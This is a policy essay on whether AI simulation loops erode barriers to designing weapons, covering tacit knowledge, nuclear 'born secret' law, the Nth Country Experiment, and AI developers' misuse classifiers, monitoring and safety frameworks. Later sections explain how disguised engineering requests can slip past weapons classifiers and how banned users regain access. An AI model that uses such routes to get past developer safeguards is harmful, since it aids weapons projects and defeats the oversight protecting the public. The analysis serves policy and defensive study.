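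MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed weapons designers at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, who had some of the world's most powerful computers and used simulation programs of up to a million lines of code. The designers insisted that the programs did not remove the need for human judgement. At the time, the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers.

This is good evidence that documents and simulators were not enough for these programmes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union also had to produce the nuclear material in a country devastated by war, so missing skills explain only part of the four years. The American designers may have been right about judgement, but they had an interest in saying that software could not replace them. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device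 reasonably quickly, so their argument is strongest for sophisticated designs that have to work reliably.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, makes a similar argument about AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. One of her examples is a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that needed five years to produce a weapon, even though the institute that had designed it supplied samples and extensive instructions. The plant's staff could not fill the gaps in the instructions until a team from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local equipment and conditions still took years of testing.

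Ouagrham-Gormley thinks many assessments treat tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of practical tips that someone could write down. She describes several other kinds:

- Individuals have skills they are unaware of, which others pick up only by working next to them for a long time.
- A team knows things collectively that no single member fully understands, and much of this disappears when the team breaks up.
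- An organisation has habits of working that either help people learn from each other or get in the way.

She argues that secret programmes are often especially bad at building up this knowledge because they start with little relevant expertise and the need to avoid detection keeps people from sharing what they learn. In her view, AI advice doesn't solve the problem, because a beginner can't tell whether the advice is right, and someone still has to adapt even correct instructions to the water, equipment and people in a particular laboratory. She also criticises assessments that look only at the design stage, since a project can fail at any later stage or in fitting the stages together.

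Brent and McKelvey take nearly the opposite view, setting out what makes technical projects succeed and concluding that language models can put those elements into words. They therefore argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they count on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Ouagrham-Gormley would answer that Brent and McKelvey have described only the knowledge that was easy to put into words.

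The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of project. Brent and McKelvey's best-known example is one determined man, while Ouagrham-Gormley's are large programmes with many stages and sites. One person following a known procedure needs a team's collective knowledge much less than a factory does. Her biological cases also involve living material that reacts badly to small changes in handling, so the skills for making, say, a metal part from a precise drawing may be easier to pass on than those cases suggest.

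MacKenzie and Spinardi write that even an experienced scientist sometimes needs face-to-face teaching or a long period of trial and error to gain tacit knowledge. A language model can't correct someone's grip at the bench, but it could shorten the trial and error by suggesting what to change after each failure. The 153-person laboratory trial found no clear sign of this on its hardest tasks, but its novices worked alone and for only eight weeks. A group that works together for three years with a newer model could get much further, and no public experiment has tested anything like that. Ouagrham-Gormley wants future assessments to rely on observing what scientists can and can't do with AI.

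### Materials, machines and people

Some obstacles have little to do with knowledge. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a country needs to build nuclear weapons: nuclear material, several kinds of scientist, computing power, processing plants, money, institutions that can manage a large construction project, and somewhere to build and test. A simulation feedback loop could do some of the scientists' work, but it could supply little else on the list.

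Manufacturing is a barrier even when the materials are ordinary. In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, Karvonen (2025) drew on experience of machining prototype rocket-engine parts to test models on a basic manufacturing task. They did badly, mostly because they reasoned poorly about physical objects. That result is old by the standards of AI, and in a later weekend experiment, a blogger who signs as Andy found that models could sometimes plan the machining of simple parts (*Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*). Both tests were informal, and planning a part is still easier than making it. But the trend suggests that manufacturing advice will not stay scarce for long, even if machines and skilled machinists remain scarce.

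Stewart also raises the possibility of connecting language models to manufacturing services, so that a user could have a part made without owning a workshop. That would help with parts that a commercial firm is able and willing to make, but not much with obtaining scarce materials or with assembling and testing the device.

These barriers hardly exist for some technologies, such as software. Software needs no factory, and a program that works on a faithful copy of a computer system will usually work on the real one. Anthropic reports that in computer attacks AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. One group linked to Russian espionage had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malicious software and rework the software when it was detected. This feedback came from the same kinds of product that protect the targets,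 so there was no simulator whose errors could mislead the agents.

Devices that people assemble from common parts fall in between. Someone still has to make the hardware reliable, but the parts are cheap enough to break, so the builder can correct much of what a simulator gets wrong through repeated trials. Better software matters more here because the builder doesn't need a rare material or an expensive factory.

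State-backed groups are another exception to the reassuring argument. They may already have materials, workshops and a place to test, and mainly lack engineers. The Yemen cell, whatever its backing, may have been in that position. But money and equipment don't remove every obstacle. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that Iraq bought key equipment for its nuclear programme but still needed time to learn to operate it. AI can relieve a shortage of programmers much more easily than a shortage of people who can run an unfamiliar plant.

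### How much of the difficulty is in the design?

A loop can remove only the design share of the difficulty, which varies widely between broad classes of technology. Nobody has measured this share, so the table gives rough judgements based on the evidence above. They don't indicate how dangerous a technology is or how hard it is overall.

| Class of technology | How much of the difficulty lies in design | What else people need |
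|---|---|---|
| Software | Nearly all | A realistic system to test it on |
| Devices made from common parts that depend heavily on software | A large part | Reliable assembly and repeated trials |
| High-performance machines | A moderate part | Special materials, precise manufacturing and costly trials |
| Biological and chemical products | Usually a small part for known products, more for new ones | Hands-on skill, suitable facilities and successful production at scale |
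| Technologies that depend on scarce, closely controlled materials | A small part | The materials, large plants and institutions that can run them |

The biological row needs explaining because George Mason University (2024), introducing an interview with Ouagrham-Gormley, describes knowledge as the main barrier to biological weapons. Much of the knowledge she has in mind comes from people working together in a laboratory, and a simulator's score contains very little of it, so biological weapons are a less obvious case for AI than this description might suggest. If language models become good at teaching practical skills, the barrier could fall even if simulators don't improve.

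The shares also depend on who is doing the work. A government that already has the materials, factories and a test range has dealt with most of the items in the third column, so design may be its main remaining obstacle.

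## Does secrecy still protect knowledge that can be recomputed?

When a technology is hard to build largely because it is hard to design, governments have relied partly on keeping good designs secret. An AI that repeatedly revises designs and tests them in a simulator may arrive at something similar to a secret design using only public science. Whether secrecy still works depends on what the law restricts and what kind of secret a government is trying to keep.

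### What classification does

Most government secrets become secret only when an official decides that releasing the information would harm national security. The official marks it with a level such as Secret and limits it to people who have a clearance and need it for their work. In the United States, the executive order behind this system applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. Classification therefore restricts documents and the people who have had access to them, but places no duty on an outsider who works out the same result from a textbook.

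*United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), a federal judge's ruling on a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, describes how the British physicist G. I. Taylor calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The judge observed that people with "some knowledge, ability to reason and extraordinary perseverance" can learn such things without seeing anything classified. Taylor was an expert, but a simulation feedback loop can now supply part of the knowledge and replace most of the perseverance.

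The US government can also order a private inventor to keep a patent application secret under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. But it learns of these inventions only because the inventor applies for a patent, which someone working on a weapon in secret would not do.

Some secrets are much easier to work out again than others:

| Kind of secret | Example | Could someone work it out again? |
|---|---|---|
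| A consequence of public science | The power of an explosion in a published photograph | Often |
| The right choice among many public ideas | Which of several possible designs works | Increasingly, with a simulator they can trust |
| Measurements | Results of trials that only a government has run | Not without running the trials |
| Plans and identities | Where troops are going next | No |

Secret measurements also help protect secret designs, since an outsider needs them to check a simulator's answer.

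### Information that is born secret

US law makes an exception for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, creates a category called Restricted Data, which includes "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, explain that such information is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a student with no access to government documents. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, it stays restricted until the government finds that it can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security".

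Zhang and Henderson, who work at Princeton, have in mind John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who described himself as below average. In 1976 he designed a nuclear bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified his design. Nobody built it, so the episode is better evidence of how far the law reaches than of how easy it is to design a working bomb.

The Atomic Energy Act punishes people who communicate or receive Restricted Data if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that the data will be used to do so. The government can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law. These provisions make it legally risky to share a result, but they don't prevent anyone from working it out, and they affect only people whom US courts can reach.

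The exception is also narrow, and most of the technologies that worry people have no legal equivalent of "born secret". A discovery that a missile engineer or a chemist makes at home isn't automatically secret, although export rules may limit whom they can share it with.

### The Progressive case

The best-known test of the doctrine began in February 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, asked the Department of Energy to check the technical accuracy of an article by Howard Morland. Morland, a freelance writer, had worked from interviews and public sources, and he wanted to show that government secrecy gave people a false sense of security. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

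The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. The government agreed that some of it was, but said the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had published together. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb, said in a sworn statement for the government that the article's central ideas did not appear in the public literature.

Warren sided with the government and barred publication of the article's technical parts. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, since "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement". But he worried that it could help a medium-sized country move faster by sparing it some "blind alleys". He reasoned that if he wrongly stopped the magazine, the harm to free speech could be put right later, whereas wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war.

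His reasoning applies closely to simulation loops, which also help their users avoid blind alleys. The main difference is that Morland's article would have given readers the correct answer, whereas a loop's answer is only as good as its simulator.

The injunction lasted about six months. The government gave up after other publications printed the information, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the magazine ran the article in November. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that uses nuclear secrecy as a precedent for restricting AI research, notes that the dismissal kept the Supreme Court from deciding whether "born secret" violates the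 right to free speech. That question is still open, and Warren's ruling does not bind other courts.

Another drawback of the lawsuit was that it more or less confirmed the article's accuracy, which the magazine had asked the government about. Anyone who tries to suppress a correct result faces this problem, including a government that has to tell an AI company what its model should not say.

### The Nth Country Experiment

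Long before the *Progressive* case, American officials had tested how well secrecy protected a bomb design. France had become the fourth country with nuclear weapons in 1960, and analysts had begun to write about the "Nth country", meaning the next to acquire them. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, now Lawrence Livermore, ran its Nth Country Experiment from May 1964 to April 1967. The laboratory wanted to know what a few capable physicists could achieve with no prior knowledge of nuclear weapons and only unclassified information, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The experiment started with two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

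The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, has collected what the government has released. The participants had to avoid all classified information, but they still needed security clearances because whatever they designed would be classified from the moment it existed. They could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, so that a committee member's facial expression couldn't reveal that they were on the right track.

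The laboratory judged the experiment a success. A State Department notice from the time described three young physicists who, working part-time, had reached a workable design in about three years. Officials concluded that a government with limited resources could do the same. Dobson and Selden then spent months giving classified briefings to the CIA, the State Department and other agencies.

The Department of Energy still withholds most of the details, including the list of public sources that the physicists used. Anyone could read those sources, but knowing which ones mattered would save a newcomer a lot of time. The department is protecting the selection of sources, much as it tried to do with Morland's article.

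#### Why people draw different lessons from it

On one reading, the experiment shows that secrecy no longer protected basic designs by 1967. Three people without specialist experience had produced one in only about three person-years, using the computers of the time.

The declassified papers also show that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, did not think just any three physicists could have done it. These three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and the laboratory had selected them for their ability to do independent research. They also had access to its computers and to unclassified technical support. Frank thought understanding was much harder to transfer than blueprints, and the National Security Archive connects his remarks with the argument MacKenzie and Spinardi made about tacit knowledge decades later.

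The physicists also never built anything, and their "test" was hypothetical. They learned whether their design would have worked only after their final briefing, from people who knew the secret answer. A real Nth country would have had no one to ask. The physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

Finally, the experiment covered only the design. According to the laboratory's report, the major expense would be producing the nuclear material, in a plant that would cost about $60 million at the time and employ several hundred people. The National Security Archive considers access to this material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, although it agrees that design information deserves special protection.

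So the value of keeping a design secret depends on what else is delaying the country that wants it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government needs three years for a design and eight for the materials. If it works on both at once, a loop that produces the design in a week saves no time. If it will not pay for the plant until it has a design, the loop saves nearly three years. Selden later worried about a terrorist group with technical skill and "a lot of resources", for which the design might be a larger share of the work.

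The experiment is therefore good evidence that talented people could recompute a basic design, but weak evidence that beginners could. AI might give beginners some of the talent they lack, but the physicists could not check their own answer, and more talent would not necessarily have solved that problem.

### When a model produces the result

The Atomic Energy Act assumes that a person creates information and then chooses whether to pass it on, and a language model complicates both steps. Zhang and Henderson think a model that gave someone instructions for a nuclear weapon may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them entirely from public sources. They think its developer would probably be liable. The Secretary of Energy could examine a model's output by subpoenaing its developer.

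They distinguish between models that a developer hosts and open-weight models. If a developer can filter a hosted model's answers, perhaps only the answers are born secret. If anyone can retrieve the information from public weights, the weights themselves, or the part that holds the information, may have been secret from the moment training put the information there.

A simulation loop creates more possibilities, because its result may not appear in the original weights or in any single answer. The table extends Zhang and Henderson's argument, and no court has ruled on any of these cases.

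| Where the result ends up | Who might hold restricted information | Could anyone contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| An answer from a hosted model | The user, and the developer if it keeps records | Partly; the developer can filter later answers |
| The record of a simulation loop | Whoever ran the loop, and perhaps a cloud company | Only if someone finds it |
| A hosted model retrained on a simulator | The developer | Yes; the developer can withdraw the model |
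| Public weights | Everyone who downloaded them | No |

Some of these people would not know what they had. A cloud company doesn't usually read its customers' files, and a user without training may be unable to tell a correct design from a bad one. The Act's criminal penalties depend on intent or a reason to expect harm, so they are poorly suited to such cases.

Zhang and Henderson argue that developers are more exposed legally because they have warned publicly that their models might help with nuclear weapons. Those warnings could show that they had reason to expect harm. The argument is plausible but probably overstated. *The Progressive*'s editors knew far more than a developer with a general worry, because officials had told them that this particular article contained Restricted Data. If courts treated general warnings as evidence of guilt, developers would have a reason to stop testing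 their models and publishing the results, which would make everyone less safe.

The same authors doubt that restricting information is the right approach in the long run. They suggest that if ordinary people can use models to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments may do better to focus on later steps. They described the models of the time as approaching the ability of undergraduate physics students. The strongest models are now well past that, so there is more reason to share the authors' doubt.

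### Testing for knowledge that a developer may not hold

A developer that wants to know whether its model can produce a nuclear secret has to compare the model's answer with the correct one, which is classified. Without the correct answer, staff can test the model on public physics, but they can't tell whether a detailed answer to a dangerous question is right. If it is right, they may have created Restricted Data on an ordinary office computer.

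Hiring someone with a clearance solves only part of the problem. A retired weapons designer could recognise a correct answer but could not lawfully explain it to the uncleared colleagues who train the model, so the developer might learn that something was wrong but not what to fix.

Anthropic acknowledges that this testing is difficult for a private company to do alone because nuclear information is sensitive. In April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the US weapons laboratories. NNSA staff tried to get dangerous information out of Claude in a secure environment, where they could compare its answers with what they knew. Anthropic did not disclose the findings because they were too sensitive, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

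After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones. The list was written at a classification level that let Anthropic use it, and the company built a misuse classifier from it. This is a sensible way around the problem the *Progressive* lawsuit exposed, because a list of topics to watch for reveals much less than a list of correct answers to block.

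Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, calls the arrangement security theatre. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her objection addresses the fear that a model will repeat a leaked document, but it is weaker against recomputation, because the Nth Country physicists had no access to secrets either. She is right, though, that a model without secret data may produce confident nonsense, and only the government can tell how often it does.

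These tests also need to let models use tools, because a model that answers a single question badly may do much better after twenty rounds with a simulator, as newer models have done in drug design. Zhang and Henderson want government evaluations to cover AI systems that can carry out research on their own, as well as open-weight models before release. They also want the government to publish clear thresholds and a way for smaller developers to request testing, since private conversations with officials work only for a few large companies.

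Developments in 2026 have gone only partly in that direction. The government now has more places and agencies that could do this work:

- In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service for Secret and Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services. It describes the service as part of its digital modernisation, but such a system could also give cleared staff somewhere to compare a model's answers with classified ones.
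- In August, the National Security Agency took a key role in a voluntary federal programme for testing models. As DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported, its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

The rules of that programme are also hidden. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished the framework in August but had not released it by September. There are good reasons to keep nuclear test questions secret, but those reasons don't apply to basic procedures such as how a small developer asks for a test.

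Partnerships can also end for unrelated reasons. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology. Salem (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the order could affect the nuclear work. A safeguard that only the government can check is fragile if it depends on good relations between the government and one company. It also doesn't cover models that people download and retrain in secret.

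### What researchers choose not to publish

Outside nuclear weapons, much of the secrecy depends on researchers deciding for themselves what to leave out of their papers. The best-known recent case is a 2022 commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues. Urbina and Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new medicines. A conference on chemical and biological weapons had asked the company to consider how people might misuse its software.

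In less than six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. Many of the new molecules had a higher predicted toxicity than VX, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Urbina and Ekins were uncomfortable with the results and stopped there.

In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins, the company's chief executive, describes what the team held back. They had tried to limit the details from the start, and the journal and its reviewers asked them to remove more, over several rounds that took many months. The company has never shared the molecules, although people emailed to ask for them. It also did not make or test any of them, or work out whether some of the new ones could be made.

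*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer research, rightly notes that the experiment showed how easily people could redirect a system built for designing medicines, but did not show that the new molecules were toxic. The search found VX and other known agents, which is some evidence that it could identify toxic molecules, but this doesn't show how many of its other predictions were correct.

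#### Was it right to publish?

Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought the team was right to stop once it had shown a potential threat. Others questioned how much of a threat it was. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice". She considered it premature to regulate without evidence that the technology could readily help someone develop a weapon. Elana Fertig, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, said that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the process.

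Making the molecules to settle this disagreement would be wrong, but researchers could safely resolve part of it by checking how often similar software correctly predicts the properties of harmless molecules.

Revealing that something is possible can help others do it, even when the details stay secret. The Nth Country physicists listed knowing that a bomb was possible among their advantages over the wartime scientists. Officials nevertheless let the public learn that the physicists' experiment had succeeded using only unclassified sources. Urbina and colleagues made much the same choice, probably with a better balance of benefit and risk. The possibility they reported was already fairly obvious to specialists, and publication alerted people who could act on it, including the White House science office, which asked the team for a briefing.

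Withholding the molecules protects less than it might seem to, because another skilled group could probably produce a similar list. Ekins stresses that the technology is widely available. The team therefore also proposed controls on access, such as checking users' credentials before letting them use sensitive models, data or code, and limiting what they can request.

*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* focuses on an earlier step, the data people use to build prediction models. Withholding this data is more promising than withholding predictions, because measurements are much harder to recreate. But researchers have already published a great deal of chemical data, and no one can recall the copies, so censoring is likely to work best for unreleased measurements.

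## What can AI developers restrict?

The company running a model may be able to stop it from helping to produce a dangerous design, even when a government can't classify the design because it doesn't know about it. Developers of hosted models, which run on the company's own servers, rely on usage rules, refusal training, misuse classifiers, account monitoring, regional limits and identity checks. These measures are all hard to apply to simulation loops because each request tends to look like ordinary engineering, and the simulator may run on a computer the developer can't monitor.

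### What a developer sees of a loop

In each round, a hosted model receives whatever the user's software sends it, which may be a full brief with drawings and stress results or just a list of numbers and a score. If the user works in the developer's own programming tool, the model usually also receives the code and much of the simulator's output, so the developer can examine them.

Even a full view of a project may not reveal its purpose. A request to keep a small aircraft steady in gusty wind could come from a student, a parcel company or someone building a weapon, and the right answer is much the same for all three. The brief usually has the best evidence of purpose, but it is also what a dishonest user is most likely to disguise. Disguising it may make the model's help less useful. There is weak evidence for this in the stent study, where GPT-6 Astra made a worse proposal when the researchers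 hid what the numbers described.

| Safeguard | What it relies on | What it reveals about a simulation loop |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The user's agreement to the rules | Nothing |
| Training to refuse | The current conversation | The brief and results, as the user describes them |
| Misuse classifier | Requests and answers | The same text, usually without the wider project |
| Account monitoring | Records of many sessions | Possibly the whole project, if the records exist |
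| Regional limits | Where the user appears to be | Nothing about the design |
| Verified access | The user's identity, employer and purpose | Who wants the design, but little about the design itself |

### Rules, refusals and regional limits

Anthropic prohibits weapons design and development in its usage policy. A written rule will deter few people who already intend to break it, but it lets the company close an account without proving a crime.

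Developers can train a model to tend to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub a test of 61 forbidden computer-security requests, such as writing malware, each run ten times. Without the extra safeguards in the company's products, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 81% and Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5%. Refusal rates would probably be lower for a simulation loop because a request for a steadier controller, unlike one for malware, doesn't name the harmful product.

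Regional limits are even cruder. The weapons cases include users in China and Russia whom Anthropic's regional rules should have kept out. Still, the rules let Anthropic ban some users without first deciding what they meant to do. In two biological cases, researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes, and the biological classifier let most of the work through, as Anthropic had intended. Anthropic then banned the accounts for breaking its regional rules.

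### The weapons and nuclear classifiers

In 2024, Anthropic outlined its safeguards on the page that records changes to its safety framework (Anthropic, 2026). They start with access controls, followed by classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, slower checks afterwards, and a procedure for responding to newly discovered ways around these protections. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how one of the classifiers works. Staff write rules about which content to allow, use them to produce training examples, and train a smaller AI system on those examples. When the classifier detects a restricted request to Claude Fable 5, the request goes to the less capable Opus 5 instead.

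In 2026, after investigating the weapons cases, Anthropic introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. It announced them without saying how many weapons requests they catch or how much ordinary engineering they block, so outsiders can't judge how well they work. Anthropic expects the classifiers to be "imperfect" because the underlying engineering is dual-use, but thinks it is better to start with them and improve them.

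The strongest criticism of this approach comes from Anthropic's own account of its biological cases, where the company concedes that a classifier can't reliably judge the intent of someone doing advanced dual-use research, and so can't allow all the good uses while stopping all the bad ones. The problem is at least as difficult in engineering. A biological classifier can screen for particular organisms and unusual techniques, and a weapons classifier can screen for warheads, but a request to make a bracket lighter or a control program faster may contain no such signs.

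The nuclear classifier has an easier subject, since few people need detailed help with nuclear weapons for innocent reasons. Anthropic built it from the NNSA's list of warning signs. In the company's 2025 tests on made-up conversations, it detected about 95% of the worrying ones and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. It may perform worse on real conversations, which are messier. In a simulation loop, a conversation about one component, described mainly in numbers, may not contain any of the signs on the list. That is a more practical problem in this setting than Heidy Khlaaf's objection to the classifier, which was about the model's training data.

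Classifiers also protect only the traffic they run on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people who gave feedback on Anthropic's models had access without the biological classifiers between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging. Anthropic later used a model to search the original transcripts, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

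That result is reassuring about this gap, but Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely. Anthropic itself disclosed the failure, which an outsider probably could not have found.

### How often do safeguards block harmless requests?

Developers have published several figures, but they measure different things:

| What the developer measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra refusals in ordinary use after adding an early classifier | 0.38 percentage points |
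| Harmless requests on sensitive subjects that the model itself refused | 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Permitted but sensitive security requests that the model did not help with | 11.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.1% for Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| Change in biology requests sent to a weaker model after the Fable 5 update | About 85% fewer |

The first figure is from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers. The second is from *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on that model's safety results, and the third is from Anthropic's Transparency Hub. None of them covers the new weapons classifiers or mechanical engineering.

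The 85% figure mainly shows how broad the original filter was. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. If people kept asking the same kinds of question, most of the requests diverted at launch were ones Anthropic now considers acceptable. The update helped people who wanted to understand a laboratory result or study for an exam, but professional virology, toxicology and molecular design requests still go to Opus 5. Because Anthropic diverts that work on purpose, a toxicologist's research requests might not count as false positives, even if they are rerouted every day.

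When dangerous requests are rare, even a filter with a low error rate can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in every million engineering requests belong to a weapons project, and that a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest. It would stop 9 weapons requests and about 4,000 harmless ones. Blocking every flagged request would annoy many engineers, which is an argument for using some flags to prompt a closer look at the account instead.

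Sending a request to a weaker model disrupts users less than refusing it, and can still limit the help they get. Classifiers confined a researcher studying bird flu to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged gave mainly clerical help. This approach may work less well when a model is used in a loop with a simulator, because repeated feedback can make up for some of the model's weakness, as it did in van Dijk and Vrkic's drug-design tests. A fallback model that looks safe when answering a single question could be considerably more useful to someone with a good simulator.

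### Monitoring a whole account

Account monitoring is better suited to simulation loops because it can connect requests that reveal little on their own. In the Yemen case, no single session revealed the full aim, and Anthropic found the cell through an internal investigation. A long record might show someone revising one design for weeks to improve the same score, then asking about a failed field test.

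But most people who revise a design for weeks are doing their jobs. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russian drone team and found that eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. In the Russian procurement case, each quotation request or supplier search looked routine. The company also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Software can find patterns like these, but someone with relevant knowledge still has to decide which of them matter.

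Monitoring also requires records, but some commercial customers have agreements that stop the provider from keeping their content. Anthropic now considers keeping some data necessary for safe access to its most advanced biological capabilities. Engineering firms may resist the same condition because the AI company would hold copies of their unfinished designs, which are trade secrets. A compromise might be to keep records for a limited time and let staff read them only after a serious warning, but that would make dangerous projects carried out slowly harder to recognise.

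A ban doesn't necessarily end a project either. In May 2026, Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform that served virologists in countries where the company does not offer Claude, but the operator regained access within days. Closing an account also doesn't affect what is already on the user's computer, such as the Yemen cell's offline simulation toolkit. Developers that monitor use can still interrupt the work and alert governments and other AI companies. This helps a lot while a project still depends on the model, but less once the user has a finished design.

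### Wider access for verified users

If requests don't reveal intent, a developer can vet users instead, which applies managed access to AI models. After reviewing its biological cases, Anthropic concluded that programmes for trusted users were the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities.

Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers and a Cyber Verification Program for security teams, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers less restricted models to selected institutions that already have agreements with the company, after a review that includes their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

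According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, biologists and chemists on its plan for academic laboratories can still use only Opus-class models. The company is working with the US government on a programme that would give life scientists access to its more capable Mythos-class models, and has enrolled the first participants.

A verified engineer could run a simulation loop without a classifier interrupting every few rounds, and the developer would know who was responsible for it. But existing verification programmes are for biology and computer security. Weapons classifiers are most likely to block the innocent work of mechanical and aerospace engineers, who far outnumber virologists. Checking them all would be expensive, and students, hobbyists and small firms would struggle to prove they are trustworthy.

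Credentials are also only modest evidence of good intentions. The people in Anthropic's five biological cases were working scientists, at least one at a credible institution, and some of them might have passed a check on qualifications alone. Verification therefore has to cover what the user's institution does and who it works for, and even then a developer would want to keep monitoring the account.

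### Do safety frameworks cover engineering?

Safety frameworks are supposed to strengthen safeguards as a model becomes more capable. The three largest developers' frameworks focus on a few kinds of catastrophe and mostly do not cover conventional weapons.

| Capability | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | One threshold |
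| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No separate threshold | Under study, without a threshold | Included with biological and chemical weapons |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Two thresholds | One threshold |
| Conventional weapons | Mentioned under automated research, but not tested | No threshold | No threshold |
| General engineering | No separate threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

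All three companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic comes closest to covering weapons engineering. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, including "weapons development". For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research, because it expects AI to be strong in that field and finds progress there easier to assess.

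The threshold is also very high. A simulation loop that saved a rocket group a year of programming would fall far below it. The evidence that models are below the threshold has been disputed. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research in any field. METR examined the argument, including some unpublished material, and concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported it.

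There is a reasonable case for leaving most weapons out of these frameworks, which are meant for the very worst outcomes. A guided rocket can't kill as many people as a pandemic. Anthropic handles other dangers through its usage policy, and the new weapons classifiers fall under that policy. But a usage policy only prohibits certain uses. It doesn't specify how good at weapons engineering a model must be before the company has to strengthen its safeguards, or what evidence the company would need to publish. Anthropic's drone evaluations could provide some of that evidence, but no threshold depends on them.

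Even where thresholds exist, they are less binding than they used to be. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the stricter recommendations alone. It argues that the world might be less safe if a careful company stopped while others continued. That concern is legitimate, but the policy means that crossing a threshold doesn't automatically stop a release.

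### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Anthropic has two biological and chemical thresholds, and in May 2026 it changed the one for novel weapons. The change affects how a framework would treat a simulation loop. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Since version 3.3, a model meets the threshold only if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier.

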